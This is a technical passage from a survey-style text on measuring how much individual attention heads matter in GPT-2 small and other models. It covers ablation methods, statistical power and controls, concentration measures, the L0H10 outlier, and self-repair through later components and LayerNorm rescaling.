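Many of the effects are around a hundredth of a nat, while the loss can vary by several nats from one token to another. Experimenters can still measure such small effects by running the intact and ablated models on the same text, subtracting their losses token by token, and averaging the differences. This removes most of the noise because a token that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

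If the differences have standard deviation s and the n tokens are independent, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the sample size needed to detect a difference δ. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / δ²

The table applies this to a rise of 0.01 nats, with assumed spreads of 0.3 nats for the differences in loss between the two models and 3 nats for each model's own losses. These spreads are illustrative and were not measured on GPT-2 small.

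| Design (illustration with assumed spreads) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Different text for each model | 1.4 million per model |
| Same text, independent tokens | 7,100 |
| Same text, tokens slightly correlated | 79,000 |
| Same text, tokens slightly correlated, testing all 144 heads | 197,000 |

Using the same text cuts the requirement by a factor of 200, but neighbouring tokens aren't independent, because they share a topic, a style and most of their preceding text. If a document keeps repeating an unusual name, a head that helps copy names will help many times in that document and perhaps not at all in the next. For windows of m tokens whose differences have an average correlation of ρ, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The third row assumes windows of 1,024 tokens and a correlation of 0.01, which multiplies the requirement by about 11.

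Miller found effects of this kind in real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made the standard error only 10% larger.

A common remedy is to resample whole documents. *GatedV* (2026), which compares two language model designs, draws 2,000 random samples of its test documents with replacement, recomputes the difference in loss for each, and reports the range of the middle 95%. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that allowing for dependence between neighbouring batches of Wikipedia text widened its intervals by at most 9%. The full effect of dependence could be larger, because each batch is already an average over many tokens and the test leaves out the correlation inside a batch.

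The last row of the table accounts for testing every head. If no head had any effect, testing all 144 at the 5% level would still flag about seven. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the simplest correction, dividing the 5% by the number of components tested. Asiaee also warns against checking the results as they come in and stopping when they look good, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the experimenter fixed the sample size in advance.

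Testing on more text won't remove every error. *Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth* (2026) reports that one model's perplexity varied by up to 0.45% depending on how many tokens the software processed at once, because this changed the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. That is about 0.0045 nats, nearly half the effect in the illustration, so the models with and without the head have to run with the same settings.

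### The text decides part of the answer

A narrow interval applies only to the kind of text that the experimenter sampled. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that removing the position information written by a cluster of attention heads raised the average loss by 0.0117 nats. The loss rose by 0.028 nats for tokens inside numbers, 0.016 for the first token of a word, and only 0.002 for punctuation, and it fell by 0.006 for later pieces of a word. The same ablation would therefore look more important on financial reports than on text full of rare words that the tokenizer splits into pieces.

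Effects vary even within a single task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of individual connections between GPT-2 small's components, one input at a time, on narrow tasks such as IOI. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, far less than in the illustration above, which assumes a spread 30 times the effect. A handful of sentences would be enough to detect such a connection. Effects are likely to be much harder to detect on ordinary text, because a head may do nothing useful for long stretches and then matter a great deal for one token. *Copy Suppression* found that 5% of tokens accounted for half of L10H7's loss-reducing effect, and a small sample can easily contain too many or too few of those tokens.

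### Separate data and random heads

Picking the head with the highest of 144 noisy measurements favours heads whose effect was overestimated in that sample. If every head had a true effect of zero and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.01 nats, the top head would still show an effect of about 0.026 nats on average. Measuring that head again on new text would remove this bias.

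This is why Huang divided the 200 copying examples into two halves before measuring any head. Huang used the first 100, the discovery set, only to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and the other 100, the held-out set, only to measure them. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so 100 examples were enough to order the heads reliably on this task. But both halves came from the same simple template, so the order may not hold on other text. Huang also tried only one split.

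*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) adds a third set of prompts. It finds candidate heads on the first set, ranks them on the second, and fixes the list before measuring anything on the third.

Even if an effect replicates, removing other heads could have just as large an effect, so Huang compared the chosen five heads with random sets of five. One control drew 1,000 sets from all 144 heads. The other drew 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen five, excluding those five. Matching the layers matters because four of the five were in the first two layers, where removing almost any head might greatly harm the model's performance.

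| Heads (zeroed one at a time) | Average effect on held-out examples (nats) | Range (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random five from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The range is a 95% confidence interval for the chosen heads and the middle 90% of draws for the controls. None of the 1,000 draws in either control matched the chosen five. Huang had already measured every head individually, so the controls only required averaging different groups of five, with no extra runs of the model. These averages don't show what happens when five heads are removed at once.

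Ablating random heads sometimes has a large effect too. When Wang ablated sets of heads in GPT-Neo-125M, a model about the same size as GPT-2 small, random sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads reduced in-context copying by up to 97.1%. Without that control, almost any set of heads in that model could have been mistaken for the mechanism behind copying.

### What makes two figures comparable

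Besides the text and the replacement, a report of a head's importance should state where the experimenter inserted the replacement, at which token positions, and whether later attention patterns could change. It should also give the score and its unit, the number of tokens, the intact model's loss on that text, and an uncertainty interval that accounts for the grouping of tokens into documents. If the experimenter chose the heads using the same data that produced the score, Asiaee recommends correcting the interval or stating that it is optimistic.

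*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives much of this information for its own models. It replaces head outputs with their means on natural text, just before the output matrix and at every position, and measures the loss on 10,000 documents from a collection of educational web pages. It also ablates random sets of heads for comparison.

Most published figures for GPT-2 small are harder to compare. The rises given earlier for L4H11 (0.03 nats) and L0H1 (about 0.05 nats) were measured on different texts, and the L0H1 figure covers only tokens that hadn't already occurred, so they don't show which head matters more.

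## How much does the loss rise when each head is removed?

On ordinary prose, removing a single head from GPT-2 small barely changes the loss for most heads, but removing L0H10 raises it by more than a nat. This result comes from one study that replaced each head's output with zeros on one short story. Nobody appears to have published a table of the loss increase for all 144 heads on ordinary text, for any replacement method, although notebooks and code repositories may contain one.

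### A sweep on one fairy tale

*Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (Ryu, 2023) mainly tests whether GPT-2 expects verbs that fit the nouns before them, as "shattered" fits "plate" better than "letter". Removing L0H10 made the model much worse at predicting the test verbs, whether or not they fitted, so Ryu suspected that the head helps with prediction in general. To check, Ryu removed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured the loss on Hans Christian Andersen's "The Money Box", a story of 41 sentences.

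Ryu removed each head by setting its attention values to zero before the output matrix mixes the heads, which avoids the misplaced zeros described in the previous section.

The paper reports the results as "perplexity", but its formula gives the loss in bits. In standard units the results are:

| | Bits | Nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 5.47 | 3.79 | 44 |
| Without L0H10 | 7.27 | 5.04 | 154 |
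| Change | +1.80 | +1.25 | × 3.5 |
| Largest change for 95% of heads | under 0.10 | under 0.07 | under 7.2% |

Treating 5.47 and 7.27 as ordinary perplexities would give a 33% rise in perplexity, or a 0.28-nat rise in loss, which is less than a quarter of the actual rise in loss. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 2.3% to 0.65%.

The 95% of heads whose removal changed the loss by less than 0.1 bit must be 137 of the 144, since no other count rounds to 95%. Removing any one of the other seven changed the loss by 0.1 bit or more. One of the seven is L0H10. Ryu doesn't name the other six and shows the values for individual heads only as bars in a histogram. The 0.1-bit limit covers changes in either direction, so removing some of the 137 heads may have lowered the loss.

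### How far the story can be trusted

Forty-one sentences probably contain about 1,000 tokens. If the change in loss from removing a typical head has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across tokens, as in the earlier illustration, the average change over 1,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. The story is therefore too short to distinguish a head whose removal adds 0.01 nats from one whose removal adds nothing, or to rank most of the 137 heads.

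But noise of this kind can't explain the result for L0H10. Even if the effect of removing it varied by 3 nats from token to token, the standard error would be about 0.1 nats, and the measured rise is 13 times that. The tokens of a single story aren't independent, but even if this tripled the standard error, the rise would be more than four times the tripled error.

Removing L0H10 also raised the average surprisal at the test verbs in the plausibility experiment by 2.79 bits (1.93 nats). Those sentences were written for a psychology experiment, so the head's large effect isn't limited to Andersen.

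But the story may not represent ordinary text well. The intact model's loss on it was 3.79 nats, while *Copy Suppression* reports 3.05 nats on the first 1,024 positions of 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Ryu also doesn't say whether the model processed the whole story at once or one sentence at a time. Heads that copy names and phrases from earlier in a document would have little to copy from a single sentence, so processing sentences separately would make them look less important.

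Zeroing L0H10 is a bigger limitation, because it also removes the head's average output. If L0H10 behaves like the four induction heads that did great damage when zeroed and almost none when set to their means, most of the 1.25-nat rise in loss could come from losing that average. Running the same story again with L0H10's output set to its mean would test this.

### Other measurements on general text

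*Copy Suppression* describes a partial sweep that uses mean ablation on OpenWebText and measures only each head's direct effect on the final output, not its effects through later components. In layers 0 to 8, it reports a direct effect below 0.05 nats for 107 of the 108 heads, all except L8H10. In layer 10, it reports a direct effect above 0.05 nats for 10 of the 12 heads, including L10H7.

This conflicts with another result in the same paper, where removing L10H7's direct effect raises the loss by only 0.0102 nats. The two figures could come from different samples, or the larger one could be an average of absolute changes. The paper has no table that explains the difference, so the 0.05 threshold is uncertain, though heads in later layers may still generally have larger direct effects.

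L0H10, the head whose removal raises the loss most in Ryu's sweep (by 1.25 nats), is among the 107 heads with small direct effects, so a ranking by direct effect would miss it. Almost all of that increase must have reached the output through later components, unless the head's direct effect is far larger under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* measures the total effect of zeroing each of the 144 heads on a copying task. The five heads with the largest effects were L0H0, L0H7, L1H3, L11H0 and L0H10, which averaged 0.41 nats. The same five averaged 0.27 nats on addition problems, and when Huang repeated the comparison with 500 examples, the difference between the tasks shrank from 0.14 to 0.06 nats. Zeroing these heads therefore seems to raise the loss substantially on very different inputs, which fits Ryu's conclusion that L0H10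 supports prediction in general.

The two sweeps differ on how exceptional L0H10 is. Huang lists it last of the five. If the list runs from largest effect to smallest, L0H10's effect on copying was at most about 0.41 nats, a third of the loss increase on Andersen's story, and four other heads mattered at least as much. L0H10 may be an extreme outlier only on some kinds of text.

For individual heads on more natural text, the published values are scattered across studies:

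| Head | Replacement | Text | Rise in loss (nats) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H10 | Zero | One story, 41 sentences | 1.25 | Ryu |
| L0H1 | Mean | Constructed sentences, repeated tokens | 0.04 | *The Anxiety of Influence* |
| L0H1 | Mean | Constructed sentences, new tokens | 0.05 | *The Anxiety of Influence* |
| L4H11 | Mean | Sample of the Pile | 0.03 | Wang |
| L10H7, direct effect only | Mean | OpenWebText | 0.01 | *Copy Suppression* |
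| L3H0 | Mean | Constructed sentences, repeated tokens | −0.002 | *The Anxiety of Influence* |
| L3H0 | Mean | Constructed sentences, new tokens | −0.005 | *The Anxiety of Influence* |

The table covers five heads out of 144, and researchers picked four of them because they already had a function in mind for them. L0H10's value is about 25 times the next largest, but it is the only one that comes from zero ablation, so the table can't be read as a ranking either. Wang's sample contained 8,192 tokens (32 sequences of 256), several times as many as Ryu's story, but that is still few for measuring an effect of 0.03 nats if neighbouring tokens are correlated.

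A complete table would take little computation. By the previous section's estimate, about 197,000 tokens are enough to detect an effect of 0.01 nats while testing every head. Running the intact model and 144 ablated versions on that much text would process 29 million tokens. At roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, this takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 12 minutes on a graphics processor that sustains 10¹³ per second. Ablating with means or resampled outputs would add little to that time. Huang's complete set of experiments on GPT-2 small, which includes several sweeps on short sequences, took 199 seconds on a laptop-class processor.

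### Measuring concentration

Researchers who have all 144 values may want to summarise how concentrated importance is. Economists use two measures for incomes that carry over directly. Let I(h) be the importance of head h, and let n be the number of heads. The share of the top k heads is

share(k) = (sum of the k largest values) / (sum of all n values)

The Gini coefficient compares every head with every other:

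G = Σ |I(h) − I(g)| / (2n² × average I), summed over all ordered pairs h, g

The Gini coefficient is half the average difference in importance between two heads, divided by the average importance. It is 0 if every head matters equally. If one head has all the importance and the other 143 have none, it is 143/144, or about 0.993.

The top head's share and the Gini coefficient work properly only when no value is negative. Suppose a model has three heads with importances of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4 nats. The total is 0.8, so the top head's share is 125% and the Gini coefficient is 1.17, above its usual maximum of 1. Both measures divide by the total, so they grow without limit as negative values bring it closer to zero.

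In Huang's copying results, the random sets average 0.029 nats per head. This is also a good estimate of the average over all 144 heads in the model, so their effects add up to about 4.2 nats. The top five heads contribute 5 × 0.412 = 2.06 nats, or 49% of the total.

But at least 5% of the random sets had an average of −0.033 nats or lower, so some individual heads must have had effects at least that negative. The positive effects therefore add up to more than 4.2 nats, and the top five heads account for less than 49% of that total. Their exact share can't be calculated because the paper doesn't list the individual values. The 49% figure is also for copying, with zeros as the replacement, and may not hold for prose.

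Setting every negative value to zero avoids impossible results but biases the total upward. Suppose 137 heads have no effect and each measurement has a standard error of 0.01 nats. About half the measurements will be slightly negative. Setting those to zero raises the average across all 137 heads to 0.004 nats, for a total of 0.55 nats, almost half of L0H10's effect. Taking absolute values instead doubles the error to 1.1 nats. Using more text reduces the bias, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tokens.

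The other difficulty is that the importances don't sum to the total damage from removing every head. The denominator in the formula for a share adds up the results of 144 separate experiments, each of which removes one head and leaves the other 143 in place. This sum leaves out the joint importance of heads that do the same job. If one head depends on another, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head, removing either may destroy the same behaviour, and the sum then includes that damage twice.

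In Wang's results on the Pile, ablating five induction heads raised the loss by 0.09 nats, ablating L4H11 raised it by 0.03, and ablating 24 related heads raised it by 0.21. These increases add up to 0.33, but ablating all 30 heads together raised the loss by 0.51. Ablating the groups separately therefore missed about a third of the joint increase, and ablating the 24 heads one at a time might have missed more.

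One way to get values that do add up is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the additional loss from removing a head over every possible order of removing the heads. These averages sum to the additional loss from removing all the heads, so each head's share of the total has a clear meaning. But 144 heads have far too many orders to test, so experimenters would have to sample them, and most samples would measure a head's effect in a model that is already badly damaged. Reporting the median, the largest values and the number of heads above a few stated thresholds is a simpler way to describe single-head effects.

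### What the other 143 heads could add up to

L0H10 has a large effect in Ryu's histogram, at 1.80 bits, but the 137 heads below the 0.1-bit threshold could add as much or more in total. Their increases would sum to L0H10's if they averaged only 0.013 bits (0.009 nats) each. If each were just under 0.1 bit, they would sum to almost 13.7 bits, more than seven times L0H10's.

The next table gives L0H10's share for several possible averages. It leaves out the six unnamed heads above the threshold, whose values could be 0.1 bit or more in either direction.

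| Average effect of the 137 heads (assumed, bits) | Their sum (bits) | L0H10's share |
|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | −0.7 | 161% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.013 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 21% |
| Just under 0.1 | 13.7 | 12% |

Every row is compatible with what Ryu reports. An average of 0.013 bits is about the size of the standard error estimated above for a single head on this story. The histogram would look much the same whether the 137 heads contributed nothing or as much as L0H10.

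Huang's figures suggest which rows are plausible. The 139 heads outside the top five had an average effect of about 0.015 nats (0.022 bits) on copying. If the 137 heads had the same average effect on Andersen's story, their effects would sum to about 3 bits, well above L0H10's effect. This is only a rough guide, because the eight-token copying sequences have little in common with a story.

Ryu's plausibility experiment provides more direct evidence that the less important heads matter together. As a control, Ryu tested 100 random sets of 18 heads, removing all 18 at once. Surprisal at the verbs rose by an average of 1.89 bits. About one set in eight would have included L0H10. Removing that head alone raises surprisal by 2.79 bits, so it probably accounts for around 0.35 bits of the average, and the remaining 1.5 bits come from other heads. Removing an eighth of the model's heads therefore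 does considerable damage even without L0H10, although removing 18 heads together can do more damage than the sum of their individual effects.

On this text, zero-ablating one head raises the loss far more than zero-ablating any other, but the histogram doesn't show whether the loss depends mainly on a few heads or on small contributions from many.

### An even more extreme head in Gemma-7B

Gemma-7B, a Google model with 448 heads and more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, also has an outlier in its first layer. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) zeroed one of its heads at a time and measured the loss on the next token after a passage from OpenWebText. Removing head 12 of layer 0 raised the loss by 79.78, while removing the next most important head raised it by 1.68.

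A rise of 79.78 nats is far more than a loss of information could cause. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over them would have a loss of about 12.5 nats. The ablated model must therefore be giving high probability to wrong tokens. In Li and Janson's terms, most of the damage has to be spoofing, in which the replacement misleads later layers. By contrast, lost information could explain the effect of removing L0H10 from GPT-2 small, because the model's loss without that head was 5.04 nats, still far below the 10.8 nats of an even guess over its vocabulary.

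An outlier this large makes the mean and median very different. The critical head alone adds 0.18 nats to the mean over Gemma-7B's 448 heads, which would suggest that a typical head is fairly important. Mudarisov and colleagues saw this problem most clearly in a group of 144 heads that attend to no particular position, where the critical head dominated the mean but the median was close to zero. The median better represents a typical head, but it would barely change if the critical head were excluded from the calculation. A summary of a sweep should therefore include the mean, the median and the largest single value.

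In Ryu's sweep of GPT-2 small, L0H10 adds only 0.0125 bits to the mean over all heads. This is much smaller than the 0.1-bit threshold, but it could still be a large part of the mean, because the other heads' average may be just as small.

Outliers also complicate comparisons with random heads. When Mudarisov and colleagues removed a random quarter of the heads in every layer of Gemma-7B, the loss rose by between 113 and 233 if the critical head was among them, and mostly by between 0.4 and 8.1 if it wasn't. The average over random sets therefore depended mainly on how many of them included that head. The researchers then kept it in every comparison and reported the original results separately.

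Experiments on GPT-2 small have a milder version of the same problem. A random set of five heads includes L0H10 about 3% of the time, and a random set of 50 includes it about 35% of the time. Studies that zero out heads and compare chosen sets with random ones should report how many of the random sets contain L0H10, or give results with and without it.

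## Why do early heads cost more to remove than late ones?

The heads whose removal raises GPT-2 small's loss most are mainly in its first two layers. L0H10 is the outlier on Andersen's story, and four of the five heads with the largest effects in Huang's copying test are in layer 0 or layer 1. Every later layer receives an early head's output as part of its input, so removing it changes the inputs of almost the entire model. A late head has few components after it, and these often compensate for part of the damage.

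Removing most early heads still has little effect. Only seven of the 144 heads changed the loss on the story by 0.07 nats or more, so at least 17 of the 24 heads in the first two layers had smaller effects. In a preliminary test on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated three randomly chosen early heads. Removing one lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 45 points, while removing either of the other two made almost no difference.

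### Direct and total effect

The final residual stream is a sum, so each component's output adds a definite amount to the logit of the correct next token, as long as the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. This amount is the component's direct effect. The total effect of ablating a head is the change in the output when every later component recomputes. To isolate the direct effect, an experimenter ablates the head but holds all later components at their outputs from the intact run.

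A head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small can influence 132 later heads and all 12 MLPs, while a head in layer 11 can influence only the MLP in its own layer. Later heads can also carry an early head's output to later tokens, so a change at one token can affect many later predictions. No attention layer follows layer 11, so the output of a head there affects only the prediction at its own position.

Suppose an early head marks repeated tokens but adds nothing to the logit of the correct next token. A later head uses the mark to find that token and raise its logit, and an MLP reads the later head's output and raises the logit a little more. Suppose also that a head in the last layer adds 0.5 to the same logit, and that the MLP after it subtracts part of this. The table shows the effect of ablating each head separately.

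| Contribution to the correct token's logit (invented example) | Intact | Ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ablating the early head** | | | |
| Early head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later head that uses the mark | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| MLP that reads the later head | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| **Ablating the last-layer head** | | | |
| Last-layer head | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Final MLP | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
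| Total | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.35 |

The early head has no direct effect but a large total effect. The last-layer head's total effect is smaller than its direct effect, because the final MLP subtracts less once the head's output is removed.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. Using prompts about facts, they measured the total and direct effects of whole layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while the last layers affected the output almost entirely directly.

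### Why the damage spreads

Ablating an early head removes information that later components use and also gives them inputs unlike those they saw in training. The MLP in the same layer receives an altered input, so its output changes too. Both changes reach the heads in the next layer and alter their outputs. By the last layer, the residual stream may be in a state that no text could have produced. Rushing and Nanda warn that models can respond erratically to such states (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024). Ablating a head in the last layer leaves only one MLP that could respond erratically.

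Changes of the same size may also matter more in early layers. Each layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, so a change's effect depends on its size relative to the whole stream. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work that found that the stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer. A change of length 5 is 10% of a stream of length 50, but 1% of a stream of length 500. Early heads may also write shorter vectors, which would reduce this difference.

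*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) shows how dependence on the first layer can develop in a toy transformer with four layers of four heads. Before the model had learned its task, zeroing any single head raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats. Midway through the learning transition, zeroing a first-layer head raised it by 1.0 to 1.7 nats, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for a second-layer head. Afterwards, zeroing any first-layer head raised it by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. An early head therefore becomes important only once later layers depend on its output. The experiment removed heads only by zeroing them, so much of the increase in loss may come from disturbing later layers with an unusual input rather than from losing the head's information.

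### Backup heads and the hydra effect

The idea that later components can offset an ablation came from an unexpected result in the IOI study. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that wrote directly to the output and found new ones that favoured the right name. They selected the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers. Four had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the others had a mixture of attention patterns.

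Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28, about 11% of the original 2.57. They also ranked heads by how much their importance grew after this removal. When they held the top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal, the logit difference fell sharply. This is good evidence that changes in those heads had preserved the model's performance.

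Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout randomly sets some of a model's internal values to zero during training, so the model could learn to work around missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it could still contribute in GPT-2 small.

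McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the hydra effect. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In the examples they examined most closely, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

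### Self-repair one head at a time

Rushing and Nanda tested whether the same thing happens on ordinary text when only one head is removed. They studied GPT-2 small, medium and large, three Pythia models and Llama-7B. For GPT-2 small, they used a million tokens of text and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, reasoning that a head matters mainly on relatively few tokens.

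They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The ablation replaces the head's output with one from unrelated text, which usually contributes almost nothing to the correct token's logit, so nearly all of the head's direct effect is removed. If that effect was 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.9, the self-repair is −0.4. Rushing and Nanda call a negative value breakage, because later components have made the prediction worse.

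The paper's plot of all seven models shows breakage in early layers and self-repair in many later ones, which fits the difference between early and late heads in the invented example. But the paper focuses on self-repair and doesn't investigate what causes breakage. The choice of tokens also suits late heads better. An early head may be most useful on tokens where its direct effect is negligible, so the breakage in the plot doesn't show how much the head matters on average.

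Self-repair was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original direct effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. In Pythia-410M, the direct effect of some heads had no clear relationship to the damage from removing them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

These results are in logits, so they can't be compared directly with the losses in earlier sections. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 50% and only that token's logit falls by 0.2, the loss rises by about 0.1 nats. The same fall raises the loss by less when the model is more certain of the correct token.

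### Repair by rescaling

The final LayerNorm causes some self-repair without any later head or MLP. Before GPT-2 small computes its logits, this LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S, the standard deviation of the stream's 768 values. Removing a head's output often makes the stream shorter, because that output pointed in the same direction as the outputs of other components. The new factor S′ is then smaller than S, so every remaining contribution is larger after the division.

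If nothing else responds to the ablation, Rushing and Nanda show that the change in a logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. The same formula works for the difference between two logits. Suppose the correct token leads its nearest rival by 10, and the ablated head contributed 0.5 of that lead. If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The lead falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale has offset more than a third of the damage.

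Such changes are common. For one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was measured on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. It was above 1 for 91% of them when the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. Zeros can change the scale most, but the difference varies by head. In GPT-2 small, zeroing L11H3 changed the scale much more than resampling or using the mean did, while all three replacements had similar effects on another head in the same layer.

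Rescaling makes the model more confident in whatever it was already predicting, without restoring what the head contributed. This lowers the loss if the prediction is right and raises it if wrong. Because Rushing and Nanda chose tokens where a head strongly promoted the correct answer, they probably chose tokens where rescaling helps.

The paper estimates that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This estimate is rough, partly because some individual ratios were extreme and all values were clipped to between 0% and 100% before averaging. The paper also describes the 30% both as a share of the direct effect and as a share of the self-repair, which would be equal only if the repair were complete.

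*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false questions and reversed a component's signal instead of removing it. Reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shorten the stream.

### Repair by removing opposition

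Self-repair can also happen when a later component has been cancelling part of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron in a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Ablating the head removes its 1.0, but the neuron also stops subtracting its 0.7. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3, and the formula counts 0.7 as self-repair, even though no other component has started doing what the head did. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

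Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models and measured how every neuron in the final MLP responded. In GPT-2 small, they ablated L9H11, and the final MLP has 3,072 neurons. A few neurons usually accounted for much of the compensation for the missing head, and the strongest had typically been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled. Which neurons compensated most varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

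Attention heads can also oppose earlier heads, as L10H7 does through *Copy Suppression*. Ahmad and colleagues tested whether this kind of opposition could explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. They weakened, removed and reversed the signal from two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, in steps, and measured the contributions of ten heads in layers 10 and 11. A head that switched on only when the name movers failed would show little change at first and then a jump. Seven of the ten instead changed almost linearly, contributing more to the right name as the name movers contributed less. L10H7 responded most strongly, seven times as much as the next head.

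Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. Their results support this for most of the ten heads on IOI, but two of the backup name movers showed no measurable response, and L11H10 followed a straight line only when they also controlled L10H7. Results from ten heads on one task can't show whether self-repair on ordinary text has a single cause.

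Results from larger models may not carry over to GPT-2 small either. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. It therefore lacks a general form of opposition between layers that many newer models have, though particular heads may still oppose each other.

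Some repair seems to come from one head doing the work of a removed head. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is done. But they noticed informally that the model doesn't seem to repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads.

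The order of the layers could explain part of this contrast. A replacement must come after the head it replaces and before the components that use that head's output. L4H11 supplies information to induction heads in layer 5, and there is no attention layer between them to supply it instead. A name mover in layer 9 only needs to affect the model's final output, so heads in the two later layers could replace it.

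### What a small total effect can hide

A head that contributes a lot to the intact model can have a small total effect if later components compensate for its removal. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and later components offset 0.4 of it, ablation shows an effect of only 0.1, so the head looks less important than one that contributes 0.2 with no repair. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak response to ablation as proof that a component is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to find the most important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will rarely hide them, but it could lead researchers to misjudge borderline ones.

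The total effect is still the right measure for deciding whether to remove a head, because the later components and the final LayerNorm remain in the pruned model and will respond just as they did in the ablation experiment. If the loss barely rises, it doesn't matter for this decision whether the head did little or other components offset its absence.

This argument applies only to removing one head at a time. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the remaining heads again after pruning one.

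The direct effect better describes what a late head writes to the output in the intact model, but it misses early heads such as L0H10.

### Lost information or disturbance in L0H10?

Zeroing L0H10 raises the loss on Andersen's story, but the rise could come from lost information, from the disturbance of zeroing the head, or from both. Running mean ablation and optimal ablation on the same text would help separate these causes, and the table shows three possible results.

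| Zero (measured, nats) | Mean (invented) | Optimal (invented) | What the results would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Later layers need a nearly constant vector from L0H10 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Zero and the mean both disturb later layers, but little depends on the information |
| 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.90 | Later layers depend heavily on how the output varies with the text |

First-layer heads in another small model came close to the first of these patterns. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a model trained to continue number sequences in which each number is a multiple of the previous one plus a constant. Its first-layer heads had almost no direct effect, and mean-ablating them raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that their outputs depend little on the input, although the error doubled.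 Because the task is far simpler than predicting English, this result is weak evidence about which pattern L0H10 would follow.

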